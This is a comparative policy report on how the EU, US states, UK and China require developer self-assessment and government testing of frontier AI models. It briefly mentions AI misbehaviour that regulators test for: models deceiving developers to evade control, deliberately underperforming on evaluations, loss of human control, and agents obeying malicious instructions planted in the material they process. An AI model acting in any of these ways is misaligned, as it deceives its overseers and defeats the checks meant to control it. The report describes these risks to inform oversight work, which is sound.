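# Developer self-assessment and state testing of frontier AI: have China, the United States, the EU and the United Kingdom converged, and why?

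## Developer self-assessment, state testing and what counts as convergence

China, the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom oversee the most capable AI models in ways that look broadly similar. In each, developers write much of the risk assessment, and government evaluators test some of the models. It is unclear how deep the resemblance goes or what caused it. The arrangement may simply suit a technology that its developers understand better than anyone else. AI companies may have steered governments towards it, the same experts may have advised all four, or governments may lack the staff and legal powers for anything more demanding. Choosing among these explanations requires defining a few terms, including a stricter sense of "convergence" than the one used in everyday political talk.

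### The documents and the tests

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), a white paper with authors from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, universities and research institutes, defines the term more narrowly, as highly capable foundation models (models trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks) that could have capabilities dangerous enough to put public safety at severe risk. The definition covers possible as well as proven danger because many of the precautions the paper recommends come before anyone knows what a model can do. It excludes narrow systems, however harmful, which Anderljung and colleagues would leave to more targeted rules. One such system, built for drug discovery, produced over 40,000 candidates, including known chemical weapons, when researchers set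 it to look for the most toxic molecules it could find.

Legislators need something they can measure, and they often use computation, the number of arithmetic operations that went into training a model. Anderljung and colleagues suggested using it only as an initial filter, because it is a rough proxy for performance, which good data and new algorithms also improve.

Self-assessment is a developer's own written judgement of its model's risks and of whether its safeguards suffice. It usually rests on two documents, a safety framework and a model report. The safety framework is a standing document that sets out which risks the developer tests for, at what thresholds it acts and what it then does. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) already cited versions at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, each under a different name. In the model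 report, the developer applies its framework to one model and gives the results. Companies tend to publish these reports as "system cards" or "model cards".

Dangerous-capability tests supply much of the evidence in a model report. Evaluators give the model tasks that stand in for the steps of a harmful activity, such as finding an exploitable flaw in software, then score its performance against the threshold in the framework. Anderljung and colleagues worried about models that could help non-experts make biological or chemical weapons, produce highly persuasive disinformation tailored to individuals, carry out offensive hacking on a catastrophic scale, or evade human control through deception. A negative result is weaker evidence than a positive one because capabilities can appear unpredictably, evaluators can miss them, and new techniques can draw more out of a model after its release.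 Anderljung and colleagues therefore want developers to repeat the assessment when significant new information comes in.

Suppose a developer's framework sets a threshold at the ability to take a person without scientific training through the design and synthesis of a biological weapon. If tests suggest that the model falls below the threshold, the developer releases it. If the model reaches the threshold, the developer has committed to hold the release until it has added safeguards that block such help, or to cancel the release if no safeguard is good enough. Governments have also used thresholds to trigger reporting. Under US Executive Order 14110 of 2023, as Kolt and colleagues describe it, a developer that trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on genetic sequence data, had to give the federal government information about the training, about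 who held the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and about the results of adversarial testing. The developer still decided whether to release the model.

State testing means that a government body, or someone acting on its behalf, tests a model. It differs from reading the developer's documents, which an official can do without using the model. Government evaluators have pre-deployment access when they can use a model before the public does.

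### Other ways to control the same risk

Scholars use the term "management-based regulation" for rules that require a firm to plan and document how it controls a risk but do not prescribe the controls. Legislators have tried to enact several alternatives for AI.

The most direct approach is a fixed technical rule, where the state itself prescribes the control. California's S.B. 1047 came close to this by requiring developers to be able to shut a model down completely. This "kill switch" was among the bill's most controversial provisions, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine sets of frontier AI rules and proposals by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS). Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, and none of the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York has the provision. An inspector can see whether a company obeys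 a fixed rule, but the rule can become outdated. Anderljung and colleagues wanted standards that regulators could revise quickly, because the technology moves faster than ordinary rule-making.

Under licensing, a developer may not release a model, or in the stronger version even train it, until a public authority agrees. This was a respectable position in 2023, when, according to CSIS, OpenAI openly advocated it for powerful models. Anderljung and colleagues listed it as an enforcement option but warned that a badly balanced regime could stifle innovation.

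Another approach is the mandatory outside audit, in which the developer still writes its own assessment but a private third party must check its claims or its compliance. In the US, according to CSIS, California's lawmakers added a duty to retain a third-party evaluator to S.B. 53, the state's 2025 law on frontier models, then removed it before the final text. New York's lawmakers dropped a similar duty from their RAISE Act after fierce opposition. Illinois's recently approved S.B. 315 makes the audit mandatory.

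Under a liability system, the state approves nothing in advance, but a court makes the developer pay if its model causes harm. Officials don't have to judge a technology they may not understand, and the company has a reason to look for dangers that no rule covers. But a claimant has to show that the model caused the harm, and the threat of damages deters a company only up to the amount it could pay, which is a serious limit for the catastrophes that frontier AI rules are meant to prevent.

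These options combine easily. Anderljung and colleagues proposed risk assessment by developers together with outside scrutiny, with licensing as a possible further step. A country's use of self-assessment is therefore weak evidence of how strict it is, unless we also know what outside checks and enforcement support the assessment.

### Five questions for comparing two systems

1. Who writes the assessment? Usually the developer does, because it has the information. Kolt and colleagues describe a standing information deficit on the government side, and give as an example the early drafts of the EU's AI Act, which failed to address foundation models at all.

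2. Who sets its criteria? A company that chooses its own thresholds can also move them. Where legislators define the harms, they may define them differently: CSIS found that current US state bills count a risk as catastrophic only above a high number of deaths or a billion dollars of damage, whereas the EU's definition takes in violations of rights and environmental harm. Two model reports with identical headings can therefore answer to different standards.

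3. Who tests the model? It may be the developer's staff, a firm that the developer pays, or a government institute.

4. Does the tester enter by right or by invitation? Aviation regulators have legal authority for sweeping inspections of new aircraft technology, as Kolt and colleagues point out. American government evaluators of AI work under agreements with the companies. An invited tester has a reason to stay on good terms with its host.

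5. What follows a bad result? Possibly nothing. The tester may tell the company in private, or publish, or a regulator may order more safeguards or stop the release. Anderljung and colleagues held that the assessment should determine whether and how a model goes out, but that leaves open who has the last word when developer and tester disagree.

Two countries could each have a developer that publishes a model report and a government institute that tests the model a month before release. In one, the institute tests at the company's request and reports its findings privately, and the company decides whether to release the model. In the other, a statute lets the institute demand the model and lets a regulator delay the release. Both countries would get a tick in a table column for "pre-release testing". Pollitt (2001), in *Clarifying Convergence*, similarly complained that OECD tables of public-management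 reform used an asterisk to show that a country had adopted a given reform, which made it hard to know whether one asterisk was equal to another.

### What political scientists mean by convergence

Clark Kerr's older definition of convergence is "the tendency of societies to grow more alike", which Colin Bennett quoted in a widely cited review, *What Is Policy Convergence and What Causes It?* (1991). Knill (2005), in *Introduction*, defines policy convergence more exactly as any increase in the similarity of one or more characteristics of a policy across a given set of jurisdictions over a given period. The characteristics may be the policy's objectives, its instruments or the settings of those instruments. In AI policy, preventing catastrophic misuse would be an objective, a compulsory model report would be an instrument, and the number of operations above which the report is required would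 be a setting.

The definition requires an increase in similarity, so comparing policies at a single date cannot show convergence, however alike they look. O'Connor (2007), in *Socio-economic Convergence in the European Union*, recalls that welfare state scholars made this mistake for years. They compared many countries at one date and argued about convergence, although their data could show only similarity or difference. Policies have converged only if they differ less at a later date than they did at an earlier one.

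Holzinger and Knill (2005), in *Causes and conditions of cross-national policy convergence*, measure the degree of convergence by the fall in the standard deviation, a measure of spread, between two dates. They measure its direction by the movement of the average towards stricter or laxer policy. Suppose four countries score 1, 2, 6 and 7 on some scale of strictness, and later 3, 4, 4 and 5. The average stays at 4 while the standard deviation drops from about 2.5 to 0.7, so the countries have converged without becoming stricter overall. If each country had instead gone up by two points, the average would have risen to 6 with the spread unchanged. Holzinger and Knill would call that movement in the same direction, not convergence, though newspapers might well call it convergence.

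They add a third indicator, scope, which is the number of countries and policies that take part. Scope matters with only four jurisdictions because three could converge while the fourth remains far from them. They also warn that direction often makes no sense for instruments, since one can rarely assume that one instrument is stricter than another. Whether a compulsory outside audit is stricter than a voluntary government test, for example, depends on the auditor, the test and the consequences. The four AI regimes can't be accurately scored on a single scale, so they have to be compared question by question.

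Governments can also be alike on one level and differ on another, for example by using the same policy instrument for different purposes. Houlihan's *Sport policy convergence* gives the example of elite sport, in which countries have invested heavily and in similar ways for different reasons. East Germany sought diplomatic recognition, while Canada sought a stronger national identity. The paper also shows that whether countries appear to converge depends on the level of detail. Three countries may halve the gap in their spending per head on youth sport over ten years, yet diverge in how they fund it if all three once paid from the education budget and now pay from three different budgets.

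The gap between instruments and results is wider still. Holzinger and Knill distinguish policy outputs (what governments adopt) from outcomes (what the policies achieve). They limit their theory to outputs because, they argue, a policy's adoption "is a poor predictor of its implementation". Pollitt divides convergence into four stages: people begin to talk about the same ideas, authorities decide to adopt them, organisations start to work in more similar ways, and the results grow alike. A reform can stall at any stage. Britain adopted a national citizen's charter in 1991, France in 1992, and Belgium and Italy in 1993. But the Italian government had to relaunch its charter two years later, and in a 1998 survey most Italians could not remember having heard of it. The four governments might likewise adopt the same vocabulary of AI frameworks and evaluations while the work behind it differs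 or hardly takes place.

None of these definitions includes a cause. Knill stresses that similar policies may spread from one country to another or arise from separate domestic events. Bennett, as Holzinger and Knill report, listed four causes: emulation, networks of élites, harmonisation through law, and what he called penetration, for which his main examples were multinational businesses pressing governments to align their rules. Holzinger and Knill object that companies cannot force governments to act, and they place that kind of pressure under competition between regulators. They also list independent problem-solving, where governments facing the same problem reach the same answer on their own. Each rival explanation for the AI pattern resembles a cause on these lists, and finding that the four systems are similar would not favour any one explanation.

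### The starting point in 2023 and 2024

Convergence has to be measured from a starting date, and for frontier AI the natural one is 2023. That October, President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which included reporting duties. In November, the British government hosted the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, with China among the governments present. By then, some developers had promised the British government early or priority access to their models, as Kolt and colleagues record, and the EU was hurriedly reworking its AI Act to cover generative models. At Seoul in May 2024, 20 leading AI companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. CSIS finds that these commitments share a core with later US state laws and the EU's code of practice: a safety framework, its publication, an assessment of each model's risks, and measures to reduce them. The Trump administration turned away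 from the approach of Biden's order, so US federal policy moved from its 2023 baseline.

The answer depends on the start date. In 2018 none of the four had a policy on frontier models, so there was no variation between them, and under the standard-deviation test almost any policy adopted since would count as divergence. By 2023 or 2024 there were policies to compare, although many were still promises.

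## What developers must write down

In the EU and three US states, much of what AI companies promised in 2023 and 2024 is now legally required, or will be once the statutes take effect. Large developers there must write a safety framework, apply it to each model and report what they find. Britain still relies on the companies' promises. China has required a written assessment since 2023, but it mainly covers the content chatbots produce for the public. China's documents on frontier risks are voluntary.

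### European Union

Article 53 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models to keep technical documentation ready for the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises them. They must also give information about the model to companies that build on it, and adopt a copyright policy. Article 55 adds duties for providers of models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes a model has if its training takes more than 10²⁵ operations. These providers must evaluate the model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure.

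The safety framework comes from the Safety and Security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025); Article 55 does not mention one. Independent experts drafted the Code, and Markus Anderljung, lead author of the 2023 white paper on frontier regulation, was one of the vice-chairs. Signing is voluntary. Signatories can rely on the Code to demonstrate compliance with Article 55, although following it is not conclusive proof. Companies that don't sign must still comply with the article and demonstrate this another way.

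A signatory first writes a framework, which it must finish within four weeks of notifying the Commission that a model meets the systemic-risk criteria, and at least two weeks before release. In the framework, the company defines tiers of risk, mainly by what a model can do, and describes the safeguards needed at each tier. It must also estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier its models have reached so far, and explain whether outsiders, including governments, influence its decision to proceed. The AI Office gets an unredacted copy within five business days. At least once a year after a release, the company checks whether the framework is still adequate and lists any times it failed to follow the framework.

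Next, the company identifies the model's systemic risks. Four are compulsory:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks
- loss of human control over the model
- large-scale cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of large populations or of important decision-makers

The company draws up the rest of the list itself from broad headings, such as public health and fundamental rights, and decides which of those risks its model poses. For each one, it writes scenarios of how the harm could happen.

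The developer then analyses each risk, using tests of the model and sources such as incident records, forecasts and expert interviews. The analysis must estimate how likely and how severe the harm is. The estimate need not be a number, and the Code lists "moderate" and "critical" as acceptable scores.

The Code's requirements for the tests are stricter. Evaluators must try at least as hard to draw out the model's abilities as a relevant attacker would, and must minimise the chance that the model deliberately underperforms. Where appropriate, they should have access to the version with the fewest safeguards, since testing a model that refuses dangerous requests reveals little about what it could otherwise do. Under the Code, 20 business days is enough testing time for most risks and methods.

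The company must test the model and also bring in external evaluators who do not depend on the company financially, operationally or through its management. It can forgo the external evaluators in two situations.

One is that the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model, usually one of the company's own earlier models. The company must foresee no materially different risk scenario and know of no difference in design or safeguards that could materially raise the risk. The new model must also score no higher than the reference model on light-weight benchmarks, apart from negligible or harmless increases. The reference model must have gone through the full assessment or been on the market before the Code was published in July 2025.

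The other is that the company looked for qualified evaluators early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, but failed to appoint any. It must then account for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk.

A new frontier model will rarely count as similarly safe, because its benchmark scores should beat its predecessor's. Developers of the most capable models could more plausibly claim the exemption for a shortage of evaluators. The company argues for either exemption in its own report, so how strictly the exemptions are applied depends largely on how closely the AI Office reads it.

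The company now decides whether the risk is acceptable by comparing its findings with its own risk tiers, leaving a safety margin for errors such as tests that missed part of the model's ability. It may go ahead only if it judges each systemic risk, and the overall risk, acceptable. Otherwise it has to withhold, restrict or recall the model as necessary, add safeguards and assess the model again. The European Commission's Code is an almost pure example of management-based regulation, because it sets out the order of the steps in detail but leaves the level of acceptable risk to the company, which has to describe and justify it.

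All of this goes into the model report, which the AI Office should receive by the time the model goes on the market. The company explains why the risks are acceptable, what foreseeable conditions would make them unacceptable, and how it made the decision. It supplies the results of every relevant evaluation, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each. The samples are useful because a reader with only the scores can't tell whether a low one reflects a weak model or a badly run test. The company also attaches any available reports from external evaluators and describes how it intends to develop the model over the next six months. A company that the AI Office considers to be acting in good faith may deliver the full report up to 15 business days late, provided that it sends the central justification without delay.

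The public sees much less, because companies publish only summaries of their frameworks and model reports, and only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

After release, the company updates the report when something undermines the report's reasoning, and normally every six months for its most capable models. It also gives outside researchers free access to the model, unless the model counts as similarly safe, and normally may not delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days. A first report on a serious incident is due within two days for serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment.

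Even the Code's organisational rules have needed interpretation. Signatories must divide responsibility for systemic risk among named levels of management. They can do this, for example, by assigning risk monitoring to an executive who does not also run research or products. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a legal study published more than a year after the Code, concentrates on this division of responsibility because it most needs clarification. A company can comply on paper with just an organisation chart, and the study's detailed checklist is meant to make the duty more substantial.

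Fines under the Act can reach €15 million or 3 percent of a provider's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. The Commission can also fine providers for incorrect or misleading answers to its requests for information. Its enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026, and providers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

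### United States

No US federal statute requires developers to write a safety framework or a model report. Three states do, and their laws are similar enough that the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, in *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), calls them a de facto national standard. Developers release the same models nationwide, so a rule in California affects what people in Texas can read about those models.

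| | California S.B. 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois S.B. 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit duties from 1 January 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Who receives the ordinary incident report | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Attorney General |
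| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

California's law set the pattern. Its text is reproduced in *California SB 53* (2025), an entry in AGORA, a database of AI legislation. The law defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning, which is ten times the EU's threshold. The heavier duties fall on "large frontier developers", which, together with their affiliates, had revenues above $500 million in the previous year.

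A large developer must publish a framework describing its approach to ten subjects, including its thresholds for dangerous capabilities, its safeguards, its use of third-party assessors and the security of its model weights. The legislature chose the subjects and defined catastrophic risk, but each developer sets its own thresholds. The developer must then comply with its framework, so the state can punish it for breaking its commitments, but a framework with few commitments leaves the state little to enforce. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

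S.B. 53 requires frontier developers to publish a transparency report for each new model by the day of release. A smaller developer need only include basic facts such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. A large one must also summarize its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results and the extent of third-party involvement. A system card containing this information meets the requirement. Since the large developers were already publishing system cards, the law required little new writing from them. In the bill's findings, lawmakers acknowledge that the major developers had made frameworks an industry practice, but complain that not all of them reported consistently.

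In the EU, developers send the full report to a regulator and publish a summary. In California, they publish a summary, but no official automatically receives the assessment behind it. A developer may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details if it explains the redactions and keeps the original information for five years. The main exception is for models used inside the company. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, a large developer sends the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from such use. These summaries cover a danger that a release-day report would miss, since a developer may work with a powerful model for months before selling it.

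S.B. 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer makes them in good faith and on reasonable grounds. Only the Attorney General can sue. The law's penalty clause, like New York's, applies only to large frontier developers. A company that trains a model above the computing threshold but earns less than $500 million has duties under both laws but faces no fine under either clause for violating them.

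California's incident rule is narrow despite its short deadlines. Loss of control over a model, or theft of its weights, counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. Other harm counts only if it results from a catastrophic risk, which the law ties to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls also counts, but only if this materially increases that risk. If a model broke into another company's servers and copied its data without hurting anyone, a signatory in the EU would probably have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, but the developer might have nothing to report in California.

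Legal commentators have given different dates for when New York's RAISE Act takes effect. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act on 19 December 2025, then signed amendments that replaced its main text on 27 March 2026. Alston & Bird gave the effective date as 19 March 2026, 90 days after the first signature, while JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight* gave 1 July 2027. The later accounts of the amended law, including Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) and *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, all give 1 January 2027, as does BillTrack50's summary of the amending bill. On that timetable, only California's duties were in force in December 2026.

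The amended text, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, copies most of California's law, including the definition of catastrophic risk and both thresholds. The changes are mostly about supervision. A New York framework must describe "in detail" how the developer handles each subject. The 72-hour period starts when the developer concludes that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. A new office in the Department of Financial Services, the state's banking and insurance regulator, must approve any schedule other than quarterly for reports on internal use. Large developers must also file a disclosure statement about their ownership and contacts before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state, and renew it every two years. They also share the office's running costs. The office can make rules, so New York's requirements could become stricter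 without a new statute. California's emergency office has no comparable general power under S.B. 53.

Illinois follows the same pattern. Its transparency report has the familiar contents, and a system card again satisfies the requirement, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) identifies the compulsory yearly audit for developers with more than $500 million in revenue as the main difference. The state will learn about incidents quickly, but Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* gives 2029 as the date of the first annual public report on them, which will omit the companies' names. California's equivalent is due from January 2027 and New York's from January 2028.

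All three states let a developer meet some of its state duties by following designated federal rules. In California and New York, this covers the duty to report incidents. S.B. 53 also does not apply where federal law pre-empts it. As CSIS recounts, an executive order of December 2025 set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the White House has since asked Congress to override them. A federal law could replace the state duties or remove them.

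### China

China's binding duty comes from the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, which the Cyberspace Administration of China and six other agencies issued in July 2023. Article 17 covers services with "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capacity", a phrase broad enough to include almost any general chatbot open to the public. The provider must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities. The rule has no computing or revenue threshold, so it can apply to a small company's chatbot. It does not apply to a model that its developer uses only in-house, even if that model is far more powerful.

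The standards committee TC260 turned this short legal duty into a test. In February 2024 it published a technical document, *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service*, which preceded the national standard GB/T 45654-2025. The 2024 document lists 31 risks in five groups: content that violates "core socialist values", discrimination, commercial misconduct, violations of other people's rights, and inaccurate or unreliable output in sensitive uses such as medical information. Providers must build banks of test questions, draw random samples from them and reach fixed pass marks.

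| What the provider checks | Minimum sample | Pass mark in the 2024 text |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, read by people | 4,000 items | 96% acceptable |
| Training data, checked by keywords and classifiers | 10% of the data | 98% acceptable |
| The model's answers | 1,000 questions, from a bank of at least 2,000 | 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions, from a bank of at least 500 | At least 95% refused |
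| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions, from a bank of at least 500 | At most 5% refused |

The test in the last row prevents a provider from passing with a model that refuses every sensitive question. The model has to answer questions on subjects such as China's political system, history and ethnic groups, and presumably its answers have to be acceptable.

These samples are large enough for a fair estimate of average behaviour. If 900 of 1,000 random answers are acceptable, the true rate for the whole bank is probably within about two percentage points of 90 percent. But an average is a poor guide to the risk of catastrophic misuse, where one correct answer to a determined attacker could be enough. Providers in China also write the questions, within the committee's categories and minimum numbers, and can write easy ones. The Chinese state does fix the pass mark, which companies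 in Europe and the United States choose for themselves.

A provider may do the assessment itself or hire a third party. If it does the work itself, the 2024 text requires three people to sign the report: the company's legal representative, the manager in charge of the assessment and the manager who checked its legality. The report goes to the provincial cyberspace office, then to the national one. It is not public, so outsiders can't compare companies' results as they can with system cards. Article 21 of the Measures applies the penalties in China's cybersecurity, data and privacy laws to violations. Where those laws provide none, officials can issue warnings and order corrections, and can suspend the service if the provider refuses or the case is serious. For a company that depends on its chatbot for revenue, suspension could cost far more than a million-dollar fine.

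This procedure hardly covers frontier risks. The 2024 text advises providers to watch for models that could deceive people, copy themselves, write malware or help make biological and chemical weapons, but it sets no question bank or pass mark for any of these.

TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework, first published in September 2024 and revised a year later, is guidance for the whole sector, not a safety framework of the kind a developer writes for itself. It classifies risks, including weapons misuse and loss of control, and suggests technical and organisational responses. No developer has to apply it to a particular model and report the result.

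The Frontier AI Risk Management Framework is the closest Chinese counterpart to the documents of Anthropic or OpenAI. Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute that trains its own models, published it in July 2025 with Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy on AI safety. It uses "red lines" for intolerable outcomes and "yellow lines" for early warning signs, and takes developers through identifying risks, setting thresholds, testing models and applying safeguards. A European or American compliance officer would recognise most of it, but it is voluntary and no authority supervises its use.

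Shanghai AI Laboratory is the clear case of a Chinese developer with a published frontier framework. It is uncertain whether the leading commercial developers, such as Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu, had anything equivalent by late 2026. Zhipu promised a framework when it signed the Seoul commitments.

Staff from the Chinese companies Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei, MiniMax and Tencent are listed as contributors to the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a report written mainly by Chinese researchers. It recommends testing for dangerous capabilities before deployment, with thresholds set in advance, wherever the consequences could be widespread and hard to reverse. Western safety frameworks follow the same logic. But the report describes itself as a scholarly assessment that represents no institution's position, and contributing to it doesn't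 commit a company to anything. It suggests that Chinese experts accept the idea, but it is weak evidence that Chinese developers practise it.

### United Kingdom

British law does not require developers to write a safety framework, a model report or an incident report for frontier AI. In the July 2024 King's Speech, the government announced that it intended to regulate the most powerful models, but it had not introduced a bill by September 2026.

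The United Kingdom relies instead on the Seoul commitments. Signatories promised to publish a safety framework and to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable without adequate safeguards. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. On paper this is a strong promise, comparable with the Code's rule on when to proceed, but each company sets its own thresholds. Companies may take advice from governments, but no authority is responsible for checking the thresholds. The companies also promised to publish how they carry out the commitments, except where publication would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information out of proportion to the public benefit. A company that breaks the commitments loses some reputation and possibly some goodwill with the British government, but it faces no fine.

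The commitments also don't protect employees who report a breach, as CSIS notes. This is a gap in a voluntary system, because outsiders can't easily tell whether a company has followed its own thresholds. California protects staff responsible for assessing or managing critical safety risks when they report serious dangers or violations of S.B. 53, and bars contracts that would stop them from reporting.

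The largest developers write one framework for all their markets, and British officials can still read the system cards that companies publish to comply with S.B. 53. The absence of a British duty may therefore make little difference while other governments compel publication and the company is content with its framework. It matters more when the company wants to loosen that framework. If a developer raised the threshold at which it would withhold a model, it would have to publish its reasons within 30 days in California and send the AI Office a new version with an explanation of the change. British officials could ask for an explanation, but no statute entitles them to one.

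## What government evaluators test, and by what right

British officials have no statutory right to test a frontier model, but their institute has examined many of the most capable ones before release. The European Commission has been able to demand access to a model since August 2026, but it had apparently not used that power by the autumn. American evaluators, like the British, depend on agreements with the companies, although in June 2026 the US government also used export controls to take two models off the market. Chinese officials test public chatbots before approving them, mostly for politically sensitive and otherwise forbidden content.

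| Evaluator | What it tests for | When | By what right | What it publishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI (US Commerce Department) | Cyber, biological and other security risks | Often before release | Agreements with five developers | No model assessments since June 2026 |
| National Security Agency and partner agencies (US) | Advanced cyber capabilities | Up to 30 days before "trusted partners" get the model | Voluntary framework under Executive Order 14409 | Nothing; the benchmarks are classified |
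| AI Security Institute (UK) | Cyber, chemical and biological risks, loss of control, safeguards | Often before release | Voluntary arrangements with developers | Selected results |
| AI Office (EU) | Compliance with the AI Act, systemic risks | Mainly once a model is on the market | Articles 91 to 93 of the AI Act | Some enforcement measures |
| Cyberspace Administration and its provincial offices (China) | Mainly content | Before a public service is filed | Interim Measures of 2023 | A list of filed services |

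### The US Commerce Department's centre

The main civilian body that tests AI models for the US government began in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute. For most of 2026 it was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and that autumn it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). An executive order of 29 September directs federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" (Arnold & Porter, *What's In A Name?*, 2026).

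CAISI made its first agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024. In May 2026 it added Google, Microsoft and xAI, and a spokesperson said the two older agreements had been updated, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). No statute requires other developers to sign an agreement. CAISI said it had by then done more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. Developers often gave it versions with weakened or missing safeguards. The number of evaluations is hard to interpret, because one may be a single benchmark and another several weeks' work, and it doesn't show whether any result delayed a release.

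CAISI can test some models without anyone's agreement. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, publishes its models' weights, so anyone can run them. In September 2025 CAISI published a comparison of three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. It found that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were, on average, 12 times more likely than agents built on the American models to follow malicious instructions planted in the material they were processing. But CAISI can only test a model this way after its release, when nobody can take the weights back.

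CAISI stopped publishing its assessments in June 2026, when White House officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, told it to halt them while agencies carried out a new executive order. The officials also had it remove its May announcement of work with Google, Microsoft and xAI, according to a *Wall Street Journal* article republished by Hindustan Times as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. Staff continued testing for the government's own use. In November, Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reported that the centre had still not resumed publishing and that its officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. A month earlier, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) had relayed a report that three of its senior officials would move there.

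As a result, when a company reports in its system card that CAISI tested the model, readers have no government report to compare with the company's account. CAISI's findings may still influence the company or the White House, but outsiders can't see whether they do.

### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed the new order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. It gave security and economic agencies 60 days to create a classified process for benchmarking the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models. The agencies also had to set a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles signals intelligence and the security of classified systems, consults other officials and then decides which models qualify.

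The same agencies had to design a voluntary framework with developers. A participating developer can ask the government whether a model still under development qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", whom the developer and the government choose together. The partners get early access partly to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure before attackers have comparable tools.

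News reports usually describe the 30 days as a period before public release (e.g. Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*), but in the order's text the period ends when the trusted partners get the model. If a developer gave the government 30 days and the trusted partners another three weeks, federal testers would get the model more than seven weeks before the public.

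The framework is narrower than CAISI's agreements because only cyber capabilities count towards the threshold. A model that was poor at hacking but could help someone culture a dangerous virus would not qualify. Still, a threshold based on measured capability should identify dangerous models more accurately than the computing thresholds in the EU and California. But while a developer can calculate how much computation it used, it can't work out how its model would score on a classified benchmark.

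Some secrecy is reasonable, since published test questions can end up in training data and a detailed list of the attacks that worry the NSA would help attackers. But the Federation of American Scientists objects, in *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), that the NSA's director both helps set the standard and decides which models meet it, so no outside expert can catch a mistake. It proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, check the standards without publishing them. These centres already work with the agencies and take no money from the developers, though the extra review would take time. The Federation also wants public criteria for trusted partners, which the order lacks. That seems easier to provide, since the criteria for choosing a hospital or a power company as a partner need not reveal anything about the tests.

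The administration finished the framework on schedule, an official confirmed to CBS News on 3 August (*Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). Officials briefed companies the next day. According to Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*, the large developers had not seen the details beforehand, and people expected the framework to resemble the evaluations already under way. The framework covers only "closed" models, whose developers keep control of the weights, according to an Axios report cited in TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review ‘closed’ AI models before release* (2026). If so, it leaves out open-weight models, which are the hardest to withdraw once someone finds a problem.

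The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Neither the government nor the companies have to release the results or disclose who took part. We know that OpenAI submitted its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, only because its chief executive, Sam Altman, said so. The advocacy group Protect Democracy then obtained 132 pages of documents through a records request and lawsuit, but they revealed very little, according to Marcus's *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (2026).

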